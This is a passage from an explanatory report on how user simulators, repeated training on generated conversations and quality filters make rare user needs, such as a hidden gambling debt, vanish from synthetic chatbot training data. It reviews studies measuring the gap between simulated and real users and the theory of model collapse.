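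The derivation assumes that training reaches its optimum, but real training stops short of it. The derivation also covers only the texts that raters judge, which are an assistant's replies. Raters aren't asked whether a message sounds like a particular kind of user, such as a retired bus driver. The same sharpening plausibly carries over when the model writes the user's turns, but *γ* could be larger or smaller there.

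Not all models narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that outputs can be more or less varied than the real data, depending on the model and the dataset. Training a model directly on examples, without a reward, brought its diversity closer to the target whether it started too high or too low. A developer therefore has to measure how much its own generator narrows and can't assume a value from the formula.

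### The gamblers after sharpening

In the example of the 100,000 users, a generator that copied the consenting users perfectly gave a hidden gambling debt to 1% of its 20,000 replacements, or 200 people. Suppose the generator now sharpens with *γ* = 2, and that it makes a single choice between two categories, having the need and not having it. The need's share among the replacements becomes

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²) = 0.0001 / 0.9802 ≈ 0.01%

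That is about two people instead of 200. Milder sharpening still removes most of them:

| *γ* | Share of replacements with the need | Cases among 20,000 replacements | Share of the filled dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect copy) | 1% | 200 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 80 | 0.88% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.82% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.8% |

Gamblers make up 2% of real users. Their share of the filled dataset cannot fall below 0.8%, because the dataset still contains the 800 gamblers who consented. A developer that generated all 100,000 users, perhaps to avoid keeping real conversations, would have no such minimum. With *γ* = 2, its dataset would contain about ten gamblers, compared with 2,000 among the real users.

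For a given *γ*, a rare need loses the most share when there are only two categories, because the other 99% of users then count as one very common type. If those users were spread evenly over 33 other needs at 3% each, the gambling need would fall to about 0.34%, or 67 replacements. When *γ* is 2, a need becomes rarer only if its share is below the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same need. Sharpening therefore reduces a rare need's share most when a few common needs account for most users.

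The calculation also fits best when the generator names the user's problem before writing the conversation. If it starts writing straight away, the sharpening applies across all possible conversations rather than across problems. The gamblers then lose share if each of their conversations is less likely than each of the other users' conversations, but they could gain share if their conversations all follow one stock pattern.

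A developer who knows about the need can avoid the first loss by telling the generator to simulate a gambler. But the same sharpening then applies among the gamblers and favours their most common requests. Suppose a pretrained generator has learned that 70% of gamblers ask how to budget, 25% ask how to stop, and 5% ask how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk. Squaring these shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 88%, 11% and less than 0.5%.

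What counts as typical depends on the prompt, so sharpening can also make a need too common. This may partly explain why the models' answers in Keough's study showed too much depression. When a model fills in a depression questionnaire, the typical respondent may well be a depressed one.

### An assistant in the user's role

Companies train assistants to be clear, complete and courteous. A model trained this way can keep some of that manner when it plays a user, whereas real users leave out important information, change the subject and stop replying.

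Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, warn that just telling a model to act as a user often produces wordy, overly cooperative messages. Traces of the problem appear in how researchers set up their simulators. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that two GPT models stayed in character better when the software swapped the conversation's labels, so that the models wrote the user's messages under the assistant label. The researchers also automatically deleted the "Okay" that began every message from Google's Gemma 3.

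A simulated gambler who behaves like a typical user tells the whole story at once and thanks the assistant for its advice. A model trained on these conversations gets no training in helping a real user who ignores two suggestions about budgeting apps and mentions the gambling debt only in the fifth message, if at all.

### Twenty-four simulators and real chats

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of simulated and real chatbot users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They tested 24 user simulators: seven closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fifteen open models, and two models that researchers had trained specifically to imitate people. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with ChatGPT and GPT-4.

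The team sampled 5,000 English conversations in which people wanted code and 5,000 in which they wanted a piece of writing. A language model had already summarised each user's goal. Every simulator pursued each of these goals in a new conversation with the same assistant. The instructions told the simulator that users make typos, are lazy about typing and reveal information gradually.

Another model then described each user's behaviour, real or simulated, under six headings, which the study calls facets:

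- what the user requests and how
- how the user responds to the assistant
- what background the user gives
- the user's style of communication
- the function of each message, in two different classification schemes

These descriptions left out the topic, so that a user who asked for a poem and one who asked for a cover letter could count as behaving alike. Software turned the descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real conversations in cluster *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones, two divergences capture two kinds of failure:

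forward: KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*))

backward: KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*c*) log(*Q*(*c*)/*P*(*c*))

The forward score is high when real users often do something that simulated users rarely do, and the backward score is high in the reverse case. A third score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, reflects both kinds of mismatch by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

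Even two groups of real people never match exactly. As a baseline, the team compared each sample with other WildChat conversations that had similar goals but different users. All the simulators were much further from real users than this:

| User simulator | Jensen–Shannon, coding | Jensen–Shannon, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users (baseline) | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
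| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 + UserLM-8b | 0.257 | 0.401 |

GPT-5.4's score was about nine times the baseline for coding and 24 times for writing. Bigger models did not reliably come closer to real users. In the Llama family, the 8-billion-parameter model came closer than the 70-billion-parameter one.

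For most simulators, the forward and backward scores are nearly equal. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 0.261 forward and 0.265 backward on coding. If simulated users were only a narrower selection of real ones, the forward scores would be clearly higher. Simulated users therefore fail to do some of what real users do, and also behave in ways that real users seldom do. They move towards the generator's own version of a typical user, which differs somewhat from the typical real user.

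For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the team listed the words that distinguished these behaviours. The simulator did well at asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and spotting errors. It missed terse, businesslike messages and flat commands, and it added friendliness, thanks, greetings and farewells. Across simulators, the match was better for requests and background than for style and the function of individual messages, but the simulators were given the users' goals.

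### Training, mixing and base models

The two trained simulators, each with 8 billion parameters, did well for their size. humanlm-opinion matched the best closed models on coding. UserLM-8b had the best writing score of any single simulator, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, including some of the test conversations, so its score is weak evidence of how well it simulates users missing from the training data.

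Mehri and colleagues also directly tested whether post-training causes the gap, by comparing Qwen3.5-4B with its base model, which had only been pre-trained. On writing, the base model scored 0.557 and the post-trained model 0.609. This fits the sharpening account, but the test covered only one pair of models on one task. The base model was also still almost 28 times as far from real users as the baseline, so most of the gap for this pair must have some other source.

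Many simulators behave alike, which limits the benefit of combining them. In 30% of comparisons between simulators, the Jensen–Shannon score was below 0.10, and models from the same family were usually closest. Mixing two simulators helped when they differed in useful ways. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation improved on the better model's score, lowering it by 0.020 on coding and 0.007 on writing. Mixing gemma-4-31B-it with Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than gemma alone. Even with the best mixtures, the gap was still eight times the baseline on coding and twenty times on writing.

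### How far the WildChat result reaches

The measurements look sound. Fifteen people saw sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time. The ranking of simulators barely changed with other clustering methods or numbers of clusters. A simple classifier distinguished real from simulated users by their behaviour descriptions with at least 90.9% accuracy for every simulator. But the result depends on describing behaviour before comparing it. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text instead, all the simulators looked close to real users, which they attribute to shared topics and vocabulary.

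Part of the measured gap may come from differences between the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they're using. The baseline compares real users who all talked to OpenAI's models, so it doesn't include this difference.

For rare needs, the study's most important limit is that the simulators received their goals from real conversations. If one of the 5,000 writers wanted a letter confessing a debt, every simulator had to ask for such a letter. The study can therefore show whether a simulated user with a given goal behaves like a real one, but not whether a generator choosing its own goals would ever produce that request. The fall from 200 gamblers to two is still only calculated from the formula, and no comparable study appears to have measured such a fall among chatbot users.

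The real conversations in the comparison also exclude people who kept theirs out of public datasets. WildChat's chatbot ran on Hugging Face Spaces, a site popular with programmers, and Mehri and colleagues warn that developers are probably overrepresented among its users. The true gap could be larger for the missing users if they differ more from the generator's typical user than WildChat's users do, but the data can't show whether they do.

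The method is also too coarse to measure the rarest behaviours. With 10,000 real and simulated conversations in 500 clusters, the average cluster holds about ten real ones. A behaviour found in one user in 100,000 would probably not occur in the sample. The divergences also weight each cluster by how common it is. If a behaviour made up 0.1% of real conversations and a simulator produced it a tenth as often, the difference would add only about 0.002 to an unsmoothed forward score, compared with GPT-5.4's total of 0.261. A developer could halve such a score by making simulated users terser and still lose every rare behaviour.

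### People and models with the same errand

Another way to isolate behaviour is to give people and models identical tasks. Two research teams did this by hiring people to play the customer in τ-bench, a test in which a customer contacts an automated service agent about an order or a flight. Their results apply only partly to ordinary chatbot use, because the tasks were invented customer service problems.

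In the shopping tasks that Seshadri and colleagues used, 39.2% of the simulated users' messages contained a marker of politeness such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of the real participants' messages. Simulated users asked a question in 18.8% of their messages and real participants in 9.8%, with a rate of 4.3% among the Nigerian participants. On both measures, the human groups differed less from one another than from the simulated users. The simulated and real conversations had similar numbers of messages and words per message.

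The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. The user caused the failure in 62.2% of the conversations with real people but only 40.0% of the simulated ones. Real participants misunderstood their instructions or did only part of what the agent asked. An assistant trained on the simulated conversations would get less practice recovering from these mistakes.

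The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant, but with about 40 people in most groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

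Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 participants, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from each other. They combined six measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into an index from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

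The clearest differences were in style. Of the messages real people wrote, 29.0% were very short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Simulated customers also tended to give more specific details at once. A real customer might say only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated one adds her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase.

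Simulated users rarely expressed frustration. One human participant wrote "This is ridiculous" and demanded that the agent waive a fee. When something went wrong, simulators were more likely than people to politely suggest another approach. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The researchers counted such reactions by matching words and phrases across whole conversations, so some of the reactions they counted were unrelated to an error by the agent.

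As a simulated user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, but often when the task was clear. UserLM-8b expressed almost none. Neither reproduced the ordinary ambiguity of a person who doesn't know which details matter. This made the tasks easier for the agent, which completed 63.6% of them with real people but more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the most accommodating ones.

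The trained simulators that did well against WildChat did badly here. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index and humanlm-opinion 46.9. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these small models had trouble following the detailed role-play instructions. A simulator that resembles people in one setting may not do so in another, and a developer who needs conversations about unfamiliar needs is always, to some degree, using the simulator in a new setting.

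The human participants were acting too. A paid volunteer who pretends to have missed a flight is probably calmer than someone who really missed one, and has no reason to hide anything. Real users with a painful or shameful problem may therefore differ from the simulators even more than these participants did.

### Sensitive subjects in logged chats

Liu and colleagues avoided the role-play by using about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat and a similar public collection. The conversations covered sixteen subjects, including mental health, general health and personal finance, where many sensitive needs arise. Seven simulators received the same tasks and talked to GPT-4o-mini. One was UserLM, and the other six came from three ordinary models, each run with two sets of instructions, one to play a human user in general and one to play a person suited to the task.

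Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the ordinary models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users gave far more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and revealed more about their supposed families, past and plans. Absent users are probably more guarded than consenting ones, though nobody has measured this. If they are, the simulated users resemble them even less than they resemble the consenting users.

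The simulators also differed from real users in what they seemed to know about health. The researchers had a model list what each user apparently did and did not know about the subject. The lists for simulated users resembled the real ones fairly closely for job applications and brand names, but less closely for general health, where real people's knowledge of their own health was richer and more specific. Someone who has lived with an illness for years knows unusual details about it that a one-line task description leaves out, and a rare need may consist of such a detail.

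The ordinary models used a more varied vocabulary than real users, scoring between 112 and 153 on a standard measure of lexical variety, compared with 59.0 for real users. Simulated users can use a wide range of words while behaving in a narrow range of ways, so a developer who checks only vocabulary could conclude that the generated data are more diverse than the real data. UserLM scored 21.4, although it was closest to real users in its feedback and in the kinds of request it made. It also did not reproduce how emotion varies by subject, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

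Reading the conversations one at a time would not reveal most of these problems, as with the depression answers in Keough's study. Hathidara and colleagues found that simulators whose messages a judging model rated as realistic could still fail to match the variety of people's wording, especially when the conversation depended on clarifying a vague request.

Asking a model directly for a missing behaviour tends to produce too much of it. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had three models continue transcripts of real meetings and debates. With ordinary instructions, the models produced far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and evasive answers than the people had. When the researchers listed these behaviours and asked for them at the rate seen earlier in the transcript, the models produced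 too many. Training on human conversations led to too much repetition and redundancy. Meetings are very different from one person typing to a chatbot, but Zhou and colleagues found something similar in a small test on 50 customer service tasks. A prompt based on their own findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

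## What repeated training on generated conversations adds

Mode narrowing makes rare needs rarer in a single round of generation. If a developer trains its next generator on the first one's output, rare needs can also disappear by chance, even when the generator has no bias towards typical users. Researchers have studied this process with formulas, children's stories, encyclopedia text and photographs of faces. The main experiments did not use chatbot conversations, so applying their results to the consent gap is an inference.

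### Losing a need by chance

If a share *p* of users has a need, a randomly drawn conversation lacks it with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* conversations in a random sample lack it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If one user in 1,000 has a particular need, the probability that a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no example of it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, even though the average sample contains one.

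Suppose a developer builds a generator that copies this sample perfectly, draws 1,000 new conversations from it, and builds the next generator from those. If the sample contains no case of the need, the generator gives it a probability of zero, and so does every later generator. If the sample contains one case, the next sample again has a 37% chance of missing it. The count can also rise by chance to two or three, which makes the next sample less likely to miss the need, but the count can still fall to zero in a later round and the need is then lost permanently.

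The chance that a need has disappeared depends mainly on how many cases the average sample contains at the start:

| Cases in the average sample | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

The gamblers' need in the invented example is safe from this kind of loss, because 200 of the 20,000 replacement users have it in a perfect copy. But a request that only one in 200 of those gamblers makes belongs in the top row.

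A need that disappears from the conversations can come back, because a language model blends related examples and a pretrained one may have learned about the need from a forum. The calculation applies to needs that a generator can learn only from the conversations.

### A loss that averages hide

Repeated resampling doesn't change a need's average share across many developers. The expected share in each sample equals the share in its source, so it stays at *p* in every round. Suppose 100 developers start from the same population, where the need appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, and each resamples for ten rounds with an average of one case per sample. About 84 of them lose the need. Among the other 16, it appears in about 6.3 of every 1,000 conversations, so the average across all 100 is still one in 1,000.

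Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that when each model learns only from the previous model's output, one outcome eventually replaces all the others, which they call total collapse. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its original share. A need shared by one user in 1,000 therefore has a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of becoming the only need left.

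A measure of overall variety can also miss the loss. Let *S_m* be the expected chance, after *m* rounds, that two randomly chosen users have the same need. Seddik and colleagues show that

*S_m* = 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*m* (1 − *S*_0)

so the chance that two users have different needs shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per round. With 1,000 conversations per round, ten rounds reduce it by about 1%. A developer watching this number would see almost no change, although a need with one expected case would have an 84% chance of being gone.

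Total collapse is slow when there are many examples of each context, meaning the text that comes before the next word. According to Seddik and colleagues, with *n* examples of a context, collapse takes at least on the order of *n* rounds, and their simulations suggest that it does not take much longer. However, they warn that a language with many contexts may have few examples of each.

If we treat each subject as a context, a rare subject can collapse quickly while the dataset as a whole hardly changes. Suppose each round includes three conversations about a rare illness, and patients make three different requests equally often. The bounds of Seddik and colleagues then imply that only one request remains after three to five rounds on average. Their model treats contexts as unrelated, but a real language model can use data about similar illnesses, so it might lose the requests more slowly.

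### The first reports of model collapse

Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and brought it to a wide audience with a paper in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which it blurs separate parts together until the result hardly resembles the original. They attributed collapse mainly to finite sampling and to the fact that a model can only approximate the real distribution.

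Shumailov and colleagues' simplest case uses a normal distribution (a bell curve). A program estimates the mean and variance from *n* points, draws *n* new points from the fitted curve, and repeats. They proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the proof but point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts away from its original value, not because the tails vanish, although they do.

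*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, shows that averages are misleading here too. With a fixed sample size, the expected variance stays constant, yet the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, one round of each would leave only 75% of the variance. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others collapse. The mean also settles in each run, because it moves very little once the variance is close to zero.

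Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and then trained successive copies on generated text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts real text, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also began to produce text that the first model never would have.

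Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this experiment does not show the tails disappearing. That seems too confident, since we would also expect a shift towards likelier text if rare text were being lost. A perplexity score averaged over all the test text cannot show whether that loss occurred.

### Cut tails and wasted data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what a missing tail costs the next model. They start from scaling laws, the regular relationships by which a model's error falls as its training data grow. They assume that frequencies follow a power law, so that the *i*-th most common item has

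*p_i* ∝ *i*^(−*β*), with *β* > 1

A generator's *T*_0 real training examples will include few items much rarer than one in *T*_0. The generator therefore produces almost nothing beyond some rank *k*, which grows in proportion to *T*_0^(1/*β*).

Their simplest learner answers correctly on any item it has seen and wrongly on every other. If it trains on *T* generated examples, its error on real data is roughly proportional to

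*T*^(−*c*) + *T*_0^(−*c*), with *c* = 1 − 1/*β*

Generating more data shrinks *T*^(−*c*) but leaves *T*_0^(−*c*) unchanged. When *β* is 1.5, the paper's illustrative value, halving *T*_0^(−*c*) takes eight times as much real data. A developer whose generator learned from 80,000 consenting users could generate millions of conversations and still have the error set by those 80,000. That error covers only the consenting users' own needs. Errors on needs found only among absent users add to it.

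With *r* rounds of generation, the error becomes roughly *T*^(−*c*) + *r* *T*_0^(−*c*), so each round adds the same amount of error. If a generator thins the tail instead of cutting it off, more data still reduces the error, but more slowly.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on Wikipedia text and then on generated versions of it. They also trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In that task, each divisor works like a separate skill, and some divisors come up much less often than others. Models trained on generated answers failed to learn some divisors that models trained on the original data mastered. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an assistant never learning to handle a rare need, though arithmetic is very different from conversation.

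Adding even a small share of real data helped. The error stalled for a while and then began to fall again, and the stall was shorter with a larger share. The benefit was weaker when answers could vary, as they do in conversation, than when each question had a single right answer.

### Keeping the old data

The early experiments usually threw away all previous data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding each round's output to all the earlier data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size for training the next.

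The error on held-out stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Because the accumulating datasets were also larger, the team tested replacing the old data with generated datasets that grew to the same size. The error still rose, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test were generated, and were probably less varied than human writing.

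A model of molecular shapes gave a similar result, but a model of human faces did worse. With replacement, its output shrank to essentially a single face. With accumulation, its error still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. The team judged this from sample images, without counting how often those details appeared. Still, the result suggests that accumulation can keep average quality fairly stable while less common features vanish.

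Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, extended the comparison to further settings, including the repeated fitting of a normal distribution. Ott generalised this case from one dimension to any number of dimensions. If every round adds *n* points and the program fits the curve to all the points so far, round *i* multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*n* *i*²). The losses shrink quickly as *i* grows, and over infinitely many rounds the share that survives is

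*α_n* = sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

With 200 points per round, *α_n* is about 0.992, so on average nearly all the starting variance remains. With 20 points, it is about 0.92. For 200 points, Ott's bounds imply that the standard deviation of the final variance across runs is at most about 18% of the starting variance, so a typical run does not collapse. Under replacement, the expected variance stays at 100% of its starting value, but the variance in nearly every run goes to zero.

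This result is less reassuring for rare needs than it sounds, because needs do not follow a formula like the normal curve. A mean and a variance determine the whole normal curve, including its tails, so a program that keeps both can produce extreme values missing from its data. But a generator cannot infer from the spread of common requests that somebody will ask how to fast safely with kidney failure.

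Developers may also be unable to train on all the data they have kept. Kazdan and colleagues found "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation" when the pool grows but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. A need that one sample misses is still in the pool, so a later sample can include it. Seddik and colleagues simulated a similar process with only ten examples per round. When each model drew on all earlier data, only one of 100 runs had collapsed completely after 500 rounds. When models drew only on the last few rounds, they still collapsed, but later than when they drew on a single round.

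Theories differ on how fast the error grows without enough real data, though both analyses show that real data help. Dohmatob and colleagues find that the error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, while Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that it grows exponentially.

### Whose data the remedy protects

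Keeping real data protects the distribution of the data the developer holds, which in the consent gap comes from consenting users. Accumulation can keep hidden gambling debts near 1% of the data, their share among consenting users, but it cannot raise them to the 2% found among all users.

Seddik and colleagues also proved results for models that train on a fixed set of real data plus the latest model's output. In that case, variety stays close to its original level even if generated examples far outnumber real ones. To guarantee that the distribution itself stays close, they recommend using much less generated data than real data. Close here means close to the first model, which was trained only on the real data. Any difference between that model and the true population remains, and for a developer with a consent gap, that difference includes the absent users' needs.

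Adding real data can even make a need rarer if only the generated conversations include it. Suppose no consenting user asked how to tell a spouse that the house is at risk, but a generator learned the question from debt forums during pretraining and includes it in 100 of 20,000 replacement conversations. The developer combines these with 80,000 real conversations, so the question appears in 0.1% of the data. A new generator that copies this mixture faithfully then includes the question in only 20 of its 20,000 conversations.

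If the developer keeps the real conversations but replaces the old generated ones, the question appears about four times in the next round and about once in the round after that. Each round multiplies the question's share by *n*/(*N* + *n*), where *N* is the number of real conversations and *n* the number of generated ones, which is one fifth here. If the developer also keeps the earlier generated conversations, the share stays near 0.1%. To preserve needs that appear only in the pretraining data, a developer therefore has to keep the generated conversations that contain them or go back to a generator that can still produce them.

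These calculations assume a fair generator. With the sharpening of *γ* = 2 from the earlier example, almost none of the generated users have a gambling debt. If the developer adds nine generated batches of 80,000 users each to its 80,000 consenting users, the 800 real gamblers remain, but their share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Giving real conversations more weight in training would offset this. If each batch replaced the previous data instead, the same generator would eliminate the gamblers in about two rounds.

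Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Developers do have to stop using some private chats, however. Anthropic, for example, promises to leave a user's stored chats out of future training runs once that user opts out. If someone with a rare need opts out after the first round, the pool can lose real examples of that need. The consent gap may therefore resemble replacement more than web training does, although new conversations from consenting users keep arriving.

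### Eight meanings of collapse

Much of the dispute over model collapse comes from the term itself. After reading 28 earlier papers, Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use:

- average error rises catastrophically
- average error rises at all
- average error grows without limit over the rounds
- variance shrinks towards zero
- the relationship between error and the amount of data changes
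- whole groups of real cases vanish or blend together
- rare real cases disappear
- models begin to produce things that the real data would never contain

The definition of collapse that concerns tails is the disappearance of rare real cases, which corresponds to what Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. The disappearance of whole groups also matters if people with a rare need form a distinct group.

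Researchers can disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that the levelling off fits better with collapse being avoided.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts depend on conditions that developers of large models do not create, especially the deletion of all real data. They do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They add that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, total collapse by resampling would take an extremely long time. These arguments are a good answer to the fear that future models will become useless, but they are less relevant to a rare illness that appears in only three conversations, however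 large the whole dataset is.

They are much less reassuring about rare data, which they predict will be lost, though they can't say how much or how quickly. They note that this loss may harm marginalised groups most. They also know of no work that connects accumulation to anything other than average error. Two of the paper's authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on both of the accumulation studies above, which makes the warning about rare data more credible, since it limits what their own results can show.

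Average error is a poor measure of how well a model serves users with rare needs because there are so few of them. If all users start with the same error and it then doubles for the 0.1% with a rare need, the average rises by only 0.1%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise. Schaeffer and colleagues note that measuring error on rare cases separately can reveal a decline even when the average is stable.

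The same problem affects the largest test of mixed data discussed here. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, generated text and mixtures of the two. The generated text was either web pages that a model had rephrased or textbook-style chapters that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

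With a large training budget, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse than models trained on web text. Adding textbook-style text eventually helped when web text made up two thirds of the mixture, but not when it made up one third. Kang and colleagues conclude that rephrased text shows no sign of collapse at these scales, while textbook-style text follows some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

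By analogy, rewriting a real conversation should be safer than inventing one from a topic, because the rewrite can keep the original's unusual details. Kang and colleagues did not test this on dialogues, and they tested only one round and judged the models mainly by average error. In a separate word count, they found that generated text covered a slightly narrower range than web text. Some words that were common in the test data but rare or missing in a training set, including Danish and Turkish ones, also raised the error. Rephrased text can therefore speed up training on average and still cover fewer rare cases.

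### Filling a gap once

Error that grows without limit and variance that shrinks to zero both take many rounds of training on generated text, so neither is a risk for a developer that fills its consent gap once, from a generator trained on real text. The generated conversations can still miss rare needs in that one round. If a generator that perfectly reproduces the patterns in the consenting users' data produces 20,000 conversations, a need that one in 10,000 of those users has will be absent about 14% of the time, and a need that one in 100,000 has will be absent about 82% of the time. A generator whose output is less varied than its training data will miss more. As long as the developer keeps its real conversations, it loses none of the examples it already had.

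The risk of collapse begins when the developer uses the resulting model to write the next year's conversations. New chats from consenting users bring back those users' needs, but not needs found only among absent users. The developer can avoid passing the absent users' needs through a chain of generators by returning each year to a model trained on the original forums and memoirs. This is easiest if the developer has kept the model or the texts, because newer web collections contain more and more generated writing. By February 2024, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Schaeffer and colleagues equate that to roughly a thousandth of all the words people produce.

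## How quality filters and privacy protection remove rare conversations

A generator that retains what it learned from the debt forums may write a convincing conversation about a hidden gambling debt, but that conversation may not be used to train the assistant. Developers usually filter the generator's output, and they may also add privacy protection to avoid exposing real users. Either step can remove a rare need that the generator had represented correctly.

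### What a filter keeps

A filter scores each generated conversation and keeps those with the best scores. Some filters score similarity to reference data, for example by turning each conversation into a numerical vector and measuring its distance from the average real conversation, or by counting the words it shares with real text. Others use a reward model's score.

Suppose the developer in the invented example generates 80,000 candidate conversations and keeps the best 20,000. If 1% of the candidates involve a hidden gambling debt, a filter that kept the same share of every kind of conversation would keep about 200 of those 800. If the filter instead keeps only 5% of them, 40 remain.

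This can happen even if the filter has nothing to do with gambling. Zhou and colleagues found that real customers send very short messages far more often than simulated ones do. A filter that gives higher scores to clear, complete messages would therefore discard many of the most lifelike simulated messages. These might well include one from a gambler that says only "can they take my house".

A filter can also remove conversations that correctly represent absent users. Even if the generator happened to produce the correct number of gamblers, 1,200, a filter that matches the mix of needs among consenting users would cut them to 200.

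### Selection towards a local target

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied filters that compare generated data with an incomplete reference set. Their motivating examples were institutions such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their records. Each institution generates extra data and keeps the samples most similar to its own data. None of the experiments used chatbot conversations.

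Their mathematical model adds a filter to the case Ott analysed, in which a program repeatedly fits a normal distribution in several dimensions to a growing pool of data. In each round, the program adds only a fixed fraction of the new points to the pool, keeping those with the highest scores. The score peaks at a single target, which represents the institution's typical record. The proof assumes that the score is concave near the target, so that it falls away smoothly on all sides, and that the process starts close enough to move towards the target.

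Without a filter, accumulating data like this preserves most of the variance. With the filter, Qiao and colleagues prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The squared distance between the original distribution and the final one approaches

‖*u* − *μ*_0‖² + Tr(*Σ*_0)

where *u* is the target, *μ*_0 is the original mean and Tr(*Σ*_0) is the original variance summed over all dimensions. The distance here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. The formula gives the cost of moving every original point onto the target.

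The real records stay in the pool, but their share shrinks. If each round adds as many new records as there were real ones, the real records make up 1/(*t* + 1) of the pool after *t* rounds.

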